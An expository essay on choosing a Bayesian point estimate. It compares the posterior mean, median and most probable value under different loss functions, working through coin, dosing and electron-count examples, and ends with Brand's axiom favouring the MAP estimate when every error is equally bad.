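# Choosing a point estimate when every error is costly: the posterior mode, the posterior mean and worst-case estimators

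## Posteriors, losses and point estimates

Point estimation means choosing a single value for an unknown quantity, such as the distance to a star or the dose of a drug that a patient needs. Bayesian statisticians express what they know about the quantity as a probability for each value it might have, and they revise those probabilities as data come in. The data rarely leave only one value possible, so the best choice depends on how bad each possible error would be.

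The usual point estimates are the mean and median of the posterior, which keep errors small on average but may have little or no chance of being exactly right. Some argue instead that when every error is equally unacceptable, one should choose the most probable value, even though it may be far off when it is wrong.

### From prior to posterior

Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors*, introduce the vocabulary with a drawer of five coins. Two are fair, two land heads 60% of the time, and one lands heads 90% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it once, gets heads, and has to infer which kind of coin it is.

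Before the toss, the contents of the drawer are all there is to go on. They give probabilities of 0.4 for a fair coin, 0.4 for a 60% coin and 0.2 for the 90% coin. These are the prior probabilities. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the data would have had if the hypothesis were true, so for one head the likelihoods are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.20, 0.24 and 0.18. These add up to 0.62, and dividing each by that total gives 0.32, 0.39 and 0.29, which do add up to 1. They are the posterior probabilities, and together they form the posterior: the probability distribution over the possible values once the data are in. The recipe is Bayes' rule:

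$$P(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{hypothesis}) \times P(\text{hypothesis})}{P(\text{data})}$$

A 60% coin is the most probable, even though the 90% coin has the highest likelihood, because the drawer holds twice as many 60% coins as 90% coins. A second head would make the 90% coin the most probable, at 0.40 against 0.35 and 0.25 for the other two kinds. In both cases the most probable hypothesis has a probability below one half, so choosing it is more likely to be wrong than right, but any other choice is even more likely to be wrong.

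### Loss functions and the estimates that minimise them

The posterior does not by itself settle which value to name. For that, a statistician needs a loss function, a rule that gives the cost $L(\theta, a)$ of naming the value $a$ when the true value is $\theta$. Nobody knows $\theta$, so nobody knows the loss either, but the posterior is enough to calculate its average. The expected loss of an answer is the loss it would bring under each possible truth, times the posterior probability of that truth, added up:

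$$\text{expected loss of } a = \sum_{\theta} L(\theta, a) \, P(\theta \mid \text{data})$$

The Bayes estimator is the answer with the smallest expected loss. The name covers a whole family of estimators, since two people with the same posterior and different loss functions can get different answers, and neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh list the standard pairs:

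- Squared loss, $(\theta - a)^2$, leads to the posterior mean.
- Absolute loss, $|\theta - a|$, leads to the posterior median.
- Zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for any wrong one, leads to the most probable value. This is the maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP estimate.

These estimates can be far apart. Suppose the posterior for an unknown quantity assigns probability 0.40 to the value 0, 0.25 to 1, 0.20 to 2 and 0.15 to 10. The MAP estimate is 0. The median is 1, because the probabilities of 0 and 1 together exceed one half. The mean is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 2 + 0.15 \times 10 = 2.15$. A fourth candidate is 5, the midpoint between the smallest and largest possible values, so its error can never exceed 5.

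| Value named | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss | Chance of being exactly right | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (MAP estimate) | 16.05 | 2.15 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 1 (median) | 12.75 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 2.15 (mean) | 11.43 | 2.36 | 0 | 7.85 |
| 5 (smallest maximum error) | 19.55 | 4.35 | 0 | 5 |

Each column has its best entry in a different row, and much of the later argument depends on the reasons for this.

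Under squared loss, the expected loss of answering 0 is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.20 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 100 = 16.05$, of which 15 comes from the possibility that the truth is 10. Raising the answer above 0 reduces that term quickly and changes the others slowly. In general, the expected squared loss of an answer is the variance of the posterior (here 11.43) plus the squared distance between the answer and the posterior mean. For 0, the distance is 2.15 and its square is 4.62, which again gives a total of 16.05. Since the variance is the same for every answer, the posterior mean minimises the expected loss.

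With absolute loss, the size of each gap matters less. Moving the estimate from 0 towards 1 takes it farther from the truth with probability 0.40 and closer with probability 0.60, so the expected loss falls, by 0.20 over the whole step. Moving from 1 towards 2 takes it farther from the truth with probability 0.65 and closer with probability 0.35, so the expected loss rises. The expected loss is lowest at the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Cook (2010), in *Where to wait for an elevator*, gives an everyday example with three elevators in a row, each equally likely to arrive next. Standing in front of the middle one minimises the average walk. Someone who cares only about the longest possible walk should stand halfway between the outer two, wherever the middle one is.

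Under zero-one loss, every wrong answer has the same loss, however far it is from the true value. The expected loss of an answer is 1 minus its posterior probability, so the expected loss is 0.60 for the MAP estimate, 0.75 for the median and 1 for the other two.

If the value 10 becomes 100 but keeps its probability of 0.15, the MAP estimate stays at 0 and the median at 1, while the mean rises to 15.65 and the midpoint to 50. The midpoint depends only on which values are possible, so in the original example it would stay at 5 even if the probability of 10 were one in a million.

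A loss function can also treat overestimates and underestimates differently. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* works through the case where each unit of underestimation adds more (or less) loss than each unit of overestimation. The best estimate is then a quantile of the posterior other than the median, a point that splits the probability unevenly. If guessing too low adds three times as much loss per unit as guessing too high, the split is three quarters below and one quarter above, and the estimate in the four-value example rises from 1 to 2.

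The posterior mean may also be a value that the parameter cannot take. In the coin example, the posterior mean of the chance of heads is about 0.65. That is the right probability to put on heads at the next toss, but no coin in the drawer has that chance of heads. Brand (2018), in *Risk-averse estimation, an axiomatic approach to inference, and Wallace-Freeman without MML*, takes this as a sign that estimators which trade errors off against each other may be unsuitable when the stakes are high. Whether it is a defect depends on what the estimate is for. The value 2.15 is sensible as a forecast of an average, but certainly false as a claim about which of the four values is the true one.

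### Probability and density

In both examples so far, the unknown has a few possible values, each with its own probability. Lengths, times and rates can instead take any value in a range. For such continuous quantities, statisticians use a probability density, a curve where the area under it between two points is the probability that the quantity lies between them.

Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Continuous Random Variables*, compare this with a metal rod whose density varies along its length. The density at a point is in kilograms per metre, and multiplying it by a length gives kilograms. Likewise, a probability density is in probability per unit, and only a range of values has a probability, so the density can be larger than 1. One of their examples is a quantity between 0 and 1/3 with a constant density of 3. The probability that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2 is $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$.

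The probability shrinks with the width of the stretch. A width of 0.01 has probability 0.03, a width of 0.001 has probability 0.003, and a single point, which has no width, has probability zero. A value with probability zero can still occur. In Orloff and Bloom's example, the probability that a random person is exactly 5 feet 9 inches tall, to infinite precision, is 0, yet somebody may be exactly that tall.

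The mean and the median carry over to continuous quantities, with an integral in place of the sum, but zero-one loss does not. If every single value has probability zero, then every answer is wrong with probability 1, so all answers have the same expected loss. The usual fix is to count an answer as correct if it is close enough. Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, set the loss at 0 within a stated distance of the truth and at 1 beyond it. The best answer is then the centre of the interval (or ball, in several dimensions) of that radius that contains the most posterior probability.

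A quicker option is to report the density mode, the point where the posterior density is highest. Many textbooks also call this the MAP estimate and present it as the limit of the estimates as the stated distance shrinks to zero. Bassett and Deride constructed a posterior for which that is false, though it holds under further conditions. A more basic problem with the name is that the height of a density depends on the units (a density of 0.1 per inch is a density of 1.2 per foot), whereas the probability of a hypothesis does not. *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (Brand, 2024) therefore treats the density mode and the MAP estimate as entirely separate estimators, and the term "MAP estimate" is best kept for hypotheses that have positive probability.

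### Two meanings of a costly error

Raising the loss from every error by the same factor does not change the best estimate or make it more cautious. Multiplying every loss in the table by a million also multiplies each expected loss by a million, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. The estimate can change when some errors become worse relative to others, and here "costly errors" has two quite different meanings.

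Saying that every error is costly can mean that all errors are equally bad. Brand considers situations where "errors of all forms are extremely costly" and where one should try to avoid errors rather than balance one against another. The main example is a scientist who must choose one theory. Brand makes this precise with an error tolerance, a level of loss beyond which all errors count as equally bad, and studies what happens as the tolerance approaches zero.

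The best answer depends on the tolerance. Suppose that, in the four-value example, errors smaller than 1.5 do no harm and all larger errors are equally disastrous. The best answer is then 1, which is acceptable with probability 0.85. With a tolerance of 0.1, no answer is close enough to two of the values, so no answer does better than 0, which is acceptable with probability 0.40.

The other meaning is that large errors are disproportionately bad. Under squared loss, the loss from an error of 10 is a hundred times the loss from an error of 1. Someone with this in mind moves the estimate towards 10 because that value has probability 0.15, even though the estimate is then certain to be a little wrong.

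Risk aversion in economics fits this second meaning better. A risk-averse person will accept lower average winnings in return for less variable ones. In terms of losses, this means that each further unit hurts more than the one before. Past the error tolerance, however, a further unit of loss does not hurt at all. Brand's 2018 name for the approach, "risk-averse estimation", is therefore confusing, and the 2024 paper uses "error intolerant" instead.

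The two meanings correspond to low and high values of a single exponent. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University include a general loss, $|\theta - a|^p$, in which the exponent $p$ sets how steeply the loss rises with the size of the error. With $p = 1$ the best estimate in the example is the median, 1, and with $p = 2$ it is the mean, 2.15. Raising $p$ to 4 moves it to just under 4, and as $p$ grows without limit it approaches 5, the estimate with the smallest maximum error. (Minimax estimators apply a related idea to expected losses.) Lowering $p$ to one half moves the estimate to 0, and as $p$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the same for every error, large or small. Two people who agree that errors are intolerable can therefore choose different estimates. Someone who considers any miss as bad as any other would choose 0, while someone who mainly fears large misses would choose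 a value between 2.15 and 5.

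## The case for the posterior mean and median

For a decision theorist, the choice between 0, 1, 2.15 and 5 in the four-value example depends first on what the estimate is for. Bernardo (2001), in *Bayesian Statistics*, treats a point estimate as a decision to act as though the named value were the true one, not as an assertion that it is. The consequences of acting on a wrong value determine the loss function, from which the estimate is calculated. Bernardo accepts that any possible value of a parameter may be the Bayes estimate, depending on the loss function, so on this view an estimator can be best only for a stated purpose.

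### Stating the costs first

*Bayesian Statistics* (Robert, 2006), a lecture course, also starts from the premise that most studies exist to give a client a decision, so the statistician needs a criterion for comparing decisions. No single answer has the smallest loss under every possible truth, since 0 is best if the truth is 0 and 10 is best if the truth is 10. Choosing an answer therefore requires some form of averaging.

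The averaging rests on axioms about rational choice. One of Bernardo's examples is transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another is the sure-thing principle, which requires someone who would prefer A to B if an event happened, and also if it did not, to prefer A without knowing whether it will happen. Several different sets of such axioms imply that a coherent person acts as if every outcome had a numerical value and every uncertain event a probability, and picks the action with the best expected value. This applies to a single decision as much as to a long series.

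Bernardo argues that even estimating a physical constant can be treated as a decision, though a scientist might object that it involves none. An estimate is worth having, he says, because somebody may eventually act on it. He compares this to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's remark that a lump of arsenic is poisonous because it may kill someone, even if it never has.

Writing the losses down is the difficult part. Berger (1985), in *Utility and Loss*, points out that some consequences that matter to many businesses, such as prestige, customer goodwill and reputation, have no obvious scale of measurement. Most people therefore fall back on a standard loss. *Bayesian point estimation and prediction* (1974) noted that most applications assume a loss that is linear or quadratic in the error, although neither is appropriate in many practical situations. The case for the mean and median therefore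 has to cover both analysts who know their losses and the much more common ones who don't.

### Deriving the two estimates

Write $m$ for the posterior mean and $a$ for the value named. The error $\theta - a$ is the sum of $\theta - m$, which the statistician cannot control, and $m - a$, which depends only on the choice of $a$. Squaring the sum and averaging over the posterior gives

$$E[(\theta - a)^2] = E[(\theta - m)^2] + 2(m - a)\,E[\theta - m] + (m - a)^2.$$

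The middle term is zero because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The expected loss is therefore the variance plus the squared distance from the mean, as in the four-value example, and it is smallest when $a = m$. Lecture notes from MIT derive the same result by differentiating, and include the condition that $\theta^2$ must have a finite expectation. The minimum expected loss is the variance, so, according to the Lancaster University notes, reporting the posterior mean and variance gives both the estimate and its expected loss.

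For absolute loss, the argument about moving the answer from 0 towards 1 and then 2 carries over to a continuous posterior. As the answer moves to the right, the expected loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{da}\,E|\theta - a| = P(\theta < a) - P(\theta > a).$$

The rate is negative below the median, zero at the median and positive above it. The condition does not depend on the size of the errors, which is why the median stayed at 1 when the value 10 became 100.

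Absolute loss is the natural choice when the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size. In an example from the statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2015), searchers must choose where to start looking for a missing Robo. Starting twice as far away means twice as much ground to cover, so the blog's author chooses absolute loss and then computes an estimate.

### Why squared loss is a reasonable default

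Squared loss was historically the first loss function, which Robert credits to Legendre and Gauss, and its easy algebra has a lot to do with its survival. There is also a better argument for it. Suppose the true loss is some smooth function of the error that nobody has written down. It is zero when the error is zero and never negative, so the curve must be flat at the bottom. Near the bottom, the first term that can make a difference is then the quadratic one:

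$$L(\theta, a) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(\theta - a)^2,$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the loss at the correct answer and the remainder is of the order of the error cubed. Brand uses the same expansion, in several dimensions, as a step towards a quite different estimator. If the curvature is positive and the posterior is narrow enough for nearly all plausible errors to be small, minimising the unknown loss comes to nearly the same thing as minimising squared loss.

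One of Robert's examples shows how small an error must be for the quadratic approximation to be accurate. He uses a version of the Hellinger distance, which measures how different two probability distributions are, as the loss. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres $\theta$ and $a$, this loss equals $1 - \exp(-(\theta - a)^2/8)$, and its quadratic approximation is $(\theta - a)^2/8$. At an error of 0.5, both are 0.031. At an error of 1, the loss is 0.118 and the approximation is 0.125. At an error of 6, they are 0.99 and 4.5, because the loss levels off while the approximation keeps growing. The argument for the quadratic approximation does not cover absolute loss, which has a corner at zero instead of a flat bottom.

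The curvature of the loss may also depend on the true value. Someone who cares about percentage errors minds an error of 1 much more when the truth is 2 than when it is 200. The textbook chapter *Bayesian reports* shows that if squared errors are multiplied by a weight $w(\theta)$, the best estimate is a weighted mean, $E[w(\theta)\,\theta]/E[w(\theta)]$. Suppose the truth is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the loss is the squared percentage error. The best estimate is then 1.2, well below the ordinary mean of 1.5. If the two candidates are 1 and 1.1, the best estimate is 1.045 and the ordinary mean is 1.05, so the weights barely change the answer. The ordinary mean is therefore a much safer default when the posterior is narrow than when it is wide.

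### Bregman losses

The mean is also exactly optimal, for posteriors of any width, under a whole family of losses besides the squared one. Take any smooth, strictly convex function $\phi$, meaning one whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The Bregman loss built from it is

$$D_\phi(\theta, a) = \phi(\theta) - \phi(a) - \phi'(a)(\theta - a).$$

On a graph, this is the height of the curve at the true value $\theta$ above the tangent line drawn at the estimate $a$. With $\phi(x) = x^2$ it reduces to $(\theta - a)^2$. With $\phi(x) = x \log x$, for positive quantities, it becomes $\theta \log(\theta/a) - \theta + a$, which is not even symmetric. If the estimate is 10, the loss is 1.53 when the truth is 5 and 1.08 when the truth is 15. The posterior mean is nevertheless the best answer, and the reason is the same split as before. Averaging the definition over the posterior gives

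$$E[D_\phi(\theta, a)] = E[D_\phi(\theta, m)] + D_\phi(m, a).$$

The first term on the right does not involve $a$, and the second is zero only when $a = m$.

Banerjee, Guo and Wang (2005), in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor*, also proved a converse, that under mild conditions, if the mean minimises expected loss for every distribution, the loss must be a Bregman loss. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) follows Leonard Savage (1971) and Tilmann Gneiting (2011) in describing these losses as the ones consistent with estimating a mean.

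The theorem justifies reporting the posterior mean even when an analyst is unsure of the exact loss, as long as every candidate is a Bregman loss. But absolute loss, zero-one loss and the fourth power of the error are not Bregman losses, so for each of them, another estimate has lower expected loss under some posterior.

The order of the arguments in a Bregman divergence also matters, and *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences (2025)* treats the two orders separately. If the truth and the estimate swap places, the best estimate is the value $a$ for which $\phi'(a)$ equals the average of $\phi'(\theta)$. For $\phi(x) = x \log x$, this is the geometric mean, and a $\phi$ built from the posterior can make it the mode.

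### Repeated decisions and partial credit

Brand concedes that the standard view suits much of the everyday use of statistics. Brand's example is a program that makes hundreds of thousands of nearly interchangeable bids for online advertisements, where nobody cares about any single one. Over so many bids, the average loss per bid will be close to its expected value, so the rule with the smallest expected loss will almost certainly have the smallest total loss.

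Suppose the program made 100,000 estimates from the four-value posterior, with an independent true value each time and squared loss. Its total loss would be about 1.14 million if it always named the mean, against about 1.6 million if it always named the MAP estimate, even though the MAP estimate would be exactly right about 40,000 times and the mean never would. Small errors add only small losses, so the mean can be slightly wrong every time and still have the lower total.

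That argument depends on partial credit as well as repetition. Partial credit means that a closer answer is a better one, which favours the mean or the median. If a near miss were worth no more than a wild one, the program would do best to collect its 40,000 exact hits, so the MAP estimate would be the best choice in the long run too. Partial credit can also apply to a decision that someone makes only once. The search for Robo happens once, and starting close to the right place still saves most of the walking.

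### When the choice hardly matters

For many posteriors, the mean, median and mode give the same estimate. If the posterior is symmetric with a single peak, all three are at the centre, provided the mean exists. The centre is optimal for every loss that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows, provided the expected losses are finite.

To see why, consider zero-one loss, which steps up from 0 to 1 at some distance $r$ from the truth. The best estimate under this loss, as before, is the centre of the most probable interval of width $2r$. Sliding that interval away from the peak loses a strip of higher density at one end and gains a strip of lower density at the other, so the interval should stay centred on the peak, whatever the value of $r$. Any loss that grows with the size of the error is a sum of such steps, one for each distance at which the loss goes up.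 The centre minimises the expected loss from each step, so it also minimises the expected total. Someone who cannot tolerate the smallest error would therefore choose the same value as someone who fears only large ones. In Robert's Hellinger example with a normal posterior, the best estimate is the posterior mean, as it is under squared loss, although Hellinger loss levels off and squared loss grows without limit.

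Both halves of the condition are needed. If the posterior has two equal peaks, a person with a small tolerance for error would choose one of the peaks over the centre, although the centre would still minimise expected squared loss. And if underestimates are worse than overestimates, the best estimate is off centre even for a normal posterior.

Posteriors are rarely exactly symmetric, but with a lot of data they tend to be nearly symmetric. The logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the prior plus one term for each observation. With more data, the sum over observations grows while the prior's contribution stays the same size. Near its highest point, the sum looks more and more like a downward parabola, and a density whose logarithm is a downward parabola is normal. By the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, the posterior after a large number $n$ of observations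 is approximately normal, with its centre at the maximum likelihood estimate (the value that gives the data the highest probability) and a variance of about $1/(nF)$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information in one observation, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data changes with the parameter.

Bernardo gives the example of a survey in which 720 of 1,500 people favour a measure, with a prior centred on one half and based on earlier surveys. The posterior mean is 0.48125, the median 0.48124 and the mode 0.48123. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.0125, more than five hundred times the largest gap between these estimates. For a discrete parameter, the three estimates also tend to agree, because the posterior probability of the true value typically approaches 1 as data accumulate.

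The usual form of the theorem has several conditions:

- The model has a fixed, finite number of parameters and includes the process that generated the data.
- The observations are independent, and their distribution changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The Fisher information is positive (for several parameters, its matrix is invertible), and enough data can distinguish the true value from the others.
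- The prior density is continuous and positive around the true value, which is not on the edge of the possible range.

A large sample does not guarantee that the approximation is good. Bernardo mentions a screening test on 100 people that finds no infections, and gives a probability of 84% that the infection rate is below 1%. The Beta(½, ½) distribution, a common prior for a proportion about which nothing is known, reproduces that figure. With this prior, the posterior mean is 0.0050, more than twice the median of 0.0023. The posterior density has no highest point, because it rises without limit as the infection rate approaches zero.

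If the model is wrong, the posterior may still become normal, but around the best-fitting wrong value and often with the wrong width, so the estimates agree on a wrong value. In a mixture model, swapping the labels of two groups doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the posterior can keep two identical peaks however large the sample. The theorem often doesn't apply to models with infinitely many parameters, and David Freedman showed in 1965 that the posterior in such models may fail to converge to the truth.

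The theorem guarantees that the posterior and its normal approximation assign nearly the same probability to every event. This keeps their medians close, but not necessarily their means or modes. A tiny amount of probability very far away could still move the mean a long way, and a thin enough spike in the density could put the mode somewhere else.

### Where the mean runs into trouble

The posterior mean depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose one person out of ten tests positive for an infection, and the prior for the infection rate is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior mean of the rate is 0.167. A second analyst who works with log-odds (the logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate) gets a posterior mean of $-1.83$, which corresponds to a rate of 0.138, even though both analysts have the same data and beliefs and use squared loss. The median is 0.148 on either scale,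 because a change of scale that preserves order leaves half the probability on each side.

Defenders of the mean can reply that the two analysts use different loss functions, since one squares the error in the rate and the other squares the error in the log-odds. A client who knew which loss applied would have only one estimate to choose. That reply is fair when such a client exists, but it helps little when squared loss was only a default. For those cases, Bernardo and Robert both describe intrinsic losses, which measure how different the data would look under the estimate and under the truth, so they are the same on every scale. Bernardo's version gives an estimate of about 0.153 here.

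Another difficulty is that when the posterior has two peaks, the mean can fall between them, where there is little probability. Brand considers software that recommends a dose for a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If one condition calls for 10 mg and has probability 0.6, and the other calls for 50 mg and has probability 0.4, the mean is 26 mg, which is right for neither. The median follows the larger peak and gives 10 mg, though it too can fall between the peaks when they are evenly balanced. Whether 26 mg is a bad recommendation depends on the medicine. It may be sensible if a partial dose does partial good in both conditions. If it does no good in either, squared loss misrepresents how harmful each error is, and minimising expected loss with a more accurate loss function would rule out 26 mg. The example is therefore a strong objection to using squared loss automatically, but hardly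 an objection to choosing a loss first.

Finally, the posterior mean may not exist. Bernardo derives the posterior for the centre of a normal distribution when its spread is also unknown and there is no prior information about either. It is a Student distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of measurements. With two measurements, this is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails shrink so slowly that the integral defining the mean does not converge. Its median is the midpoint of the two measurements. The expected absolute loss is infinite for every estimate, but the difference in loss between any two estimates never exceeds the distance between them, so the expected difference is finite and the median is still the best estimate. With three measurements, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so the expected squared loss is infinite for every estimate. The mean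 is still best when estimates are compared by their expected difference in loss. With four or more measurements, the variance is finite and the expected squared losses can be compared directly.

Infinite expected losses are also awkward for the standard view because the axioms that Bernardo relies on lead to a bounded utility, under which no outcome is infinitely bad. Lecture notes from the University of Bristol likewise describe a bounded loss as a natural assumption. Squared error on an unlimited scale has no bound, so it can only approximate the real loss, and the approximation is accurate for small errors but eventually wrong for large ones. An advocate of the mean who takes the axioms literally must cap the loss somewhere, and all errors that reach the cap are equally bad. Brand's error tolerance is a very low cap of this kind.

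## The case for the most probable hypothesis when all errors are equally bad

Brand's simplest illustration of what a low cap on losses changes is a physicist who measures a tiny electric charge to find out whether an experiment released one electron or two. The physicist knows that there are no other possibilities. After the measurement, one electron has a posterior probability of 0.9 and two electrons have 0.1. The expected squared losses are:

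- 0.1 for answering 1, because the error is 1 with probability 0.1
- 0.9 for answering 2
- $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$ for answering 1.1.

The posterior mean, 1.1, minimizes expected squared loss, but the physicist is certain that the experiment did not release 1.1 electrons. Someone who cares only about being exactly right would answer 1, the most probable value.

The mean lies strictly between the two possibilities whenever both have some probability. Brand makes the same claim about the best answer under every loss that grows faster than linearly with the error, which is slightly too broad. The best answer moves away from 1 when the loss curve is flat at the bottom, because a small step towards 2 then adds almost no loss if the truth is 1 and reduces the loss if the truth is 2. The sum of the squared error and the absolute error grows faster than linearly but has a corner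 at zero, and under that loss the best answer here is exactly 1. The median is also 1, so the example counts only against squared loss and similar losses.

The dosing software from the previous section is a more practical case, in which the mean dose of 26 mg was right for neither of the two possible diagnoses. Brand would have the software settle on one diagnosis and derive the whole treatment from it, including the dose. The advantage is clearest when the two conditions call for different drugs, because averaging would give the patient a partial dose of both, which no doctor would prescribe for either condition. Brand adds that a plan based on a stated diagnosis is easier to question, so staff and patients would be more likely to trust it. That is plausible, but Brand gives no data for it, and only trials of dosing methods could confirm it.

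However, the most probable diagnosis may not call for the dose most likely to be right. Suppose there are three possible diagnoses, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the first calls for 10 mg while the other two call for 50 mg. Then 10 mg is the right dose with probability 0.4, and 50 mg is right with probability 0.6. The software should recommend 50 mg if a wrong dose is the disaster, but it should name the first condition if a wrong diagnosis is the disaster. An analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a distinct hypothesis before looking for the most probable one.

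### Risk attitudes and error tolerance

To turn these examples into a general argument, Brand separates the size of a loss from how bad a person considers it. The loss function $L(\theta, a)$ measures the size, as before. A risk attitude function $T$ converts it into a subjective loss. $T$ must have a continuous derivative and must never decrease. Given data $x$, a rational person names the value $a$ that minimises

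$$E[\,T(L(\theta, a)) \mid x\,].$$

If $T(t) = t$, this is ordinary Bayes estimation.

$T$ has an error limit of $t_0$ if it takes the same value, $V_{\max}$, for every loss of $t_0$ or more, and if $V_{\max}$ is greater than $T(0)$. Any number above $t_0$ is then an error limit too, and the smallest of them is the error tolerance. One function of this kind is

$$T(t) = 1 - (1 - t/\varepsilon)^2 \ \text{ for } t < \varepsilon, \qquad T(t) = 1 \ \text{ for } t \ge \varepsilon,$$

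which has an error tolerance of $\varepsilon$. With absolute loss and $\varepsilon = 2$, an error of 1 has a subjective loss of 0.75, while errors of 2 and 10 both have a subjective loss of 1.

The tolerance is in units of loss, so under squared loss a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.1. At that tolerance or lower, answering 1.1 in the electron example has the maximum subjective loss whichever value is true, because 1.1 is too far from both.

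### The axiom

Since $T$ is continuous and has to rise from $T(0)$ to $V_{\max}$, the tolerance can be as small as one likes but never exactly zero. Brand therefore considers a whole family of attitudes, $\{T_\varepsilon\}$, with one member for each positive $\varepsilon$, and requires $\varepsilon$ to be an error limit of $T_\varepsilon$. Brand's name for such a family is a risk attitude spectrum. For a given spectrum, an answer $a$ is inferior if there is a rival answer $b$ and a positive threshold $\varepsilon_0$ such that

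$$E[\,T_\varepsilon(L(\theta, a)) \mid x\,] > E[\,T_\varepsilon(L(\theta, b)) \mid x\,] \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon \text{ with } 0 < \varepsilon \le \varepsilon_0.$$

$b$ is better than $a$ at every tolerance below some threshold. The axiom "Avoidance of Inferior Alternatives" rules out any estimator that chooses an answer that is inferior for every possible spectrum.

This rule seems lenient, since one favourable spectrum is enough to keep an answer from being ruled out. Brand considers it incontrovertible for anyone who accepts the definition of error intolerance, and it is hard to see why someone with a very low tolerance would want an answer that does worse at every very low tolerance. The definition is much easier to dispute. It treats all errors above the tolerance as equally bad and then takes the tolerance towards zero. Nearly everything that follows depends on those two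 steps.

### Why only the MAP estimate survives

The proof is easier to follow in terms of credit than in terms of loss. Define the credit for a loss of $t$ as

$$A_\varepsilon(t) = \frac{V_{\max} - T_\varepsilon(t)}{V_{\max} - T_\varepsilon(0)}.$$

An exactly correct answer gets credit 1, an answer with a loss of $\varepsilon$ or more gets credit 0, and anything in between gets partial credit. Credit is just the subjective loss reversed and rescaled, so the answer with the smallest expected subjective loss also has the largest expected credit. We write $V_\varepsilon(a)$ for the expected credit of an answer $a$.

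Two bounds on $V_\varepsilon(a)$ do most of the work. If $a$ is exactly right, its credit is 1, so its expected credit is at least the probability of that. And $a$ has no credit at all unless the truth is in $N_\varepsilon(a)$, the set of values $\theta$ for which $L(\theta, a)$ is less than $\varepsilon$. Since credit never exceeds 1, the expected credit is at most the probability of that set:

$$P(\theta = a \mid x) \;\le\; V_\varepsilon(a) \;\le\; P(\theta \in N_\varepsilon(a) \mid x).$$

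As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, other values drop out of $N_\varepsilon(a)$, so the upper bound falls towards $P(\theta = a \mid x)$. The expected credit is between the two bounds, so it tends to the same limit.

Let $m$ be the MAP estimate and $a$ any less probable answer. As the tolerance shrinks, the expected credit of $m$ tends to a larger limit than that of $a$, so $m$ is better at every tolerance below some threshold. This argument does not depend on the shape of $T_\varepsilon$, so $a$ is inferior for every spectrum and the axiom rules it out.

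In the four-value example, 0, 1, 2 and 10 have probabilities 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. With absolute loss and the function $T$ given earlier, an error of 1 gets a credit of 0.25 when the tolerance is 2. The expected credit is then $0.40 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.4625$ for answering 0 and $0.25 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.40$ for answering 1. When the tolerance is 1 or less, only an exact answer gets credit, so the expected credits are the posterior probabilities, 0.40 and 0.25.

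The theorem has two conditions. At least one hypothesis must have positive probability, because for a continuous quantity all these limits are zero and cannot distinguish between the answers. The loss function must also be what Brand calls discriminative, meaning that values some distance from $a$ cannot have losses arbitrarily close to zero. Otherwise $N_\varepsilon(a)$ might never shrink to $a$. Under these conditions, the answer is the same whether the loss function is squared, absolute or asymmetric.

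If two hypotheses tie for the highest probability, the axiom allows either. This would happen if the physicist's instrument gave a reading equivalent to 1.5 electrons. Brand compares the tie to the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally distant bales of hay. Under squared loss, the unique best answer is 1.5, which is certainly wrong.

Earlier advocates of the MAP estimate said much less in its defence. Brand says that in 1975 Chris Wallace and David Boulton took it as the starting point for a method covering continuous quantities. Their only argument for it was that it gives the "most plausible, or least improbable account of what has been observed".

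### The 2018 and 2024 definitions

In a 2018 paper, Brand derives the same result slightly differently, using a single credit function $A$ (an "attenuation function") that decreases smoothly from a positive value and is zero beyond some threshold. An estimate $a$ earns credit $A(k\,L(\theta, a))$ when the truth is $\theta$. Raising $k$ magnifies every loss, so smaller and smaller errors earn no credit. Each $k$ has one or more best answers, and the limit of these answers as $k$ grows is what Brand then called the risk-averse estimate.

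The 2024 definition instead compares two fixed answers as the tolerance falls. The difference is easiest to see with a sharp cutoff, where an answer gets full credit within a certain distance of the truth and none beyond it. (Neither paper strictly allows this, because a sharp cutoff has no continuous derivative, but smooth functions can come as close to one as needed.) With a cutoff at 0.4 in the four-value example, every answer between −0.4 and 0.4 succeeds with probability 0.40, so all of them are best. As the cutoff shrinks, this range closes in on 0, which is the estimate under the 2018 definition. The 2024 definition compares 0 with, say, 0.3, which has no chance of success once the cutoff is below 0.3.

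The earlier definition needs a longer proof because the best answer may change with the tolerance, in which case knowing the limit of each fixed answer's expected credit is not enough. Suppose that 0 keeps its probability of 0.40 and the other 0.60 is spread evenly over 60 values from 1 to 1.59, spaced 0.01 apart. With a tolerance of 0.3, answering 1.3 succeeds with probability 0.60 and beats 0, although each value in the cluster has a probability of only 0.01. With a tolerance below 0.195, no answer can cover more than 39 of the 60 values, so 0 is best again. If there are infinitely many possible values, it might seem that ever tighter clusters could keep beating the MAP estimate however small the tolerance became.

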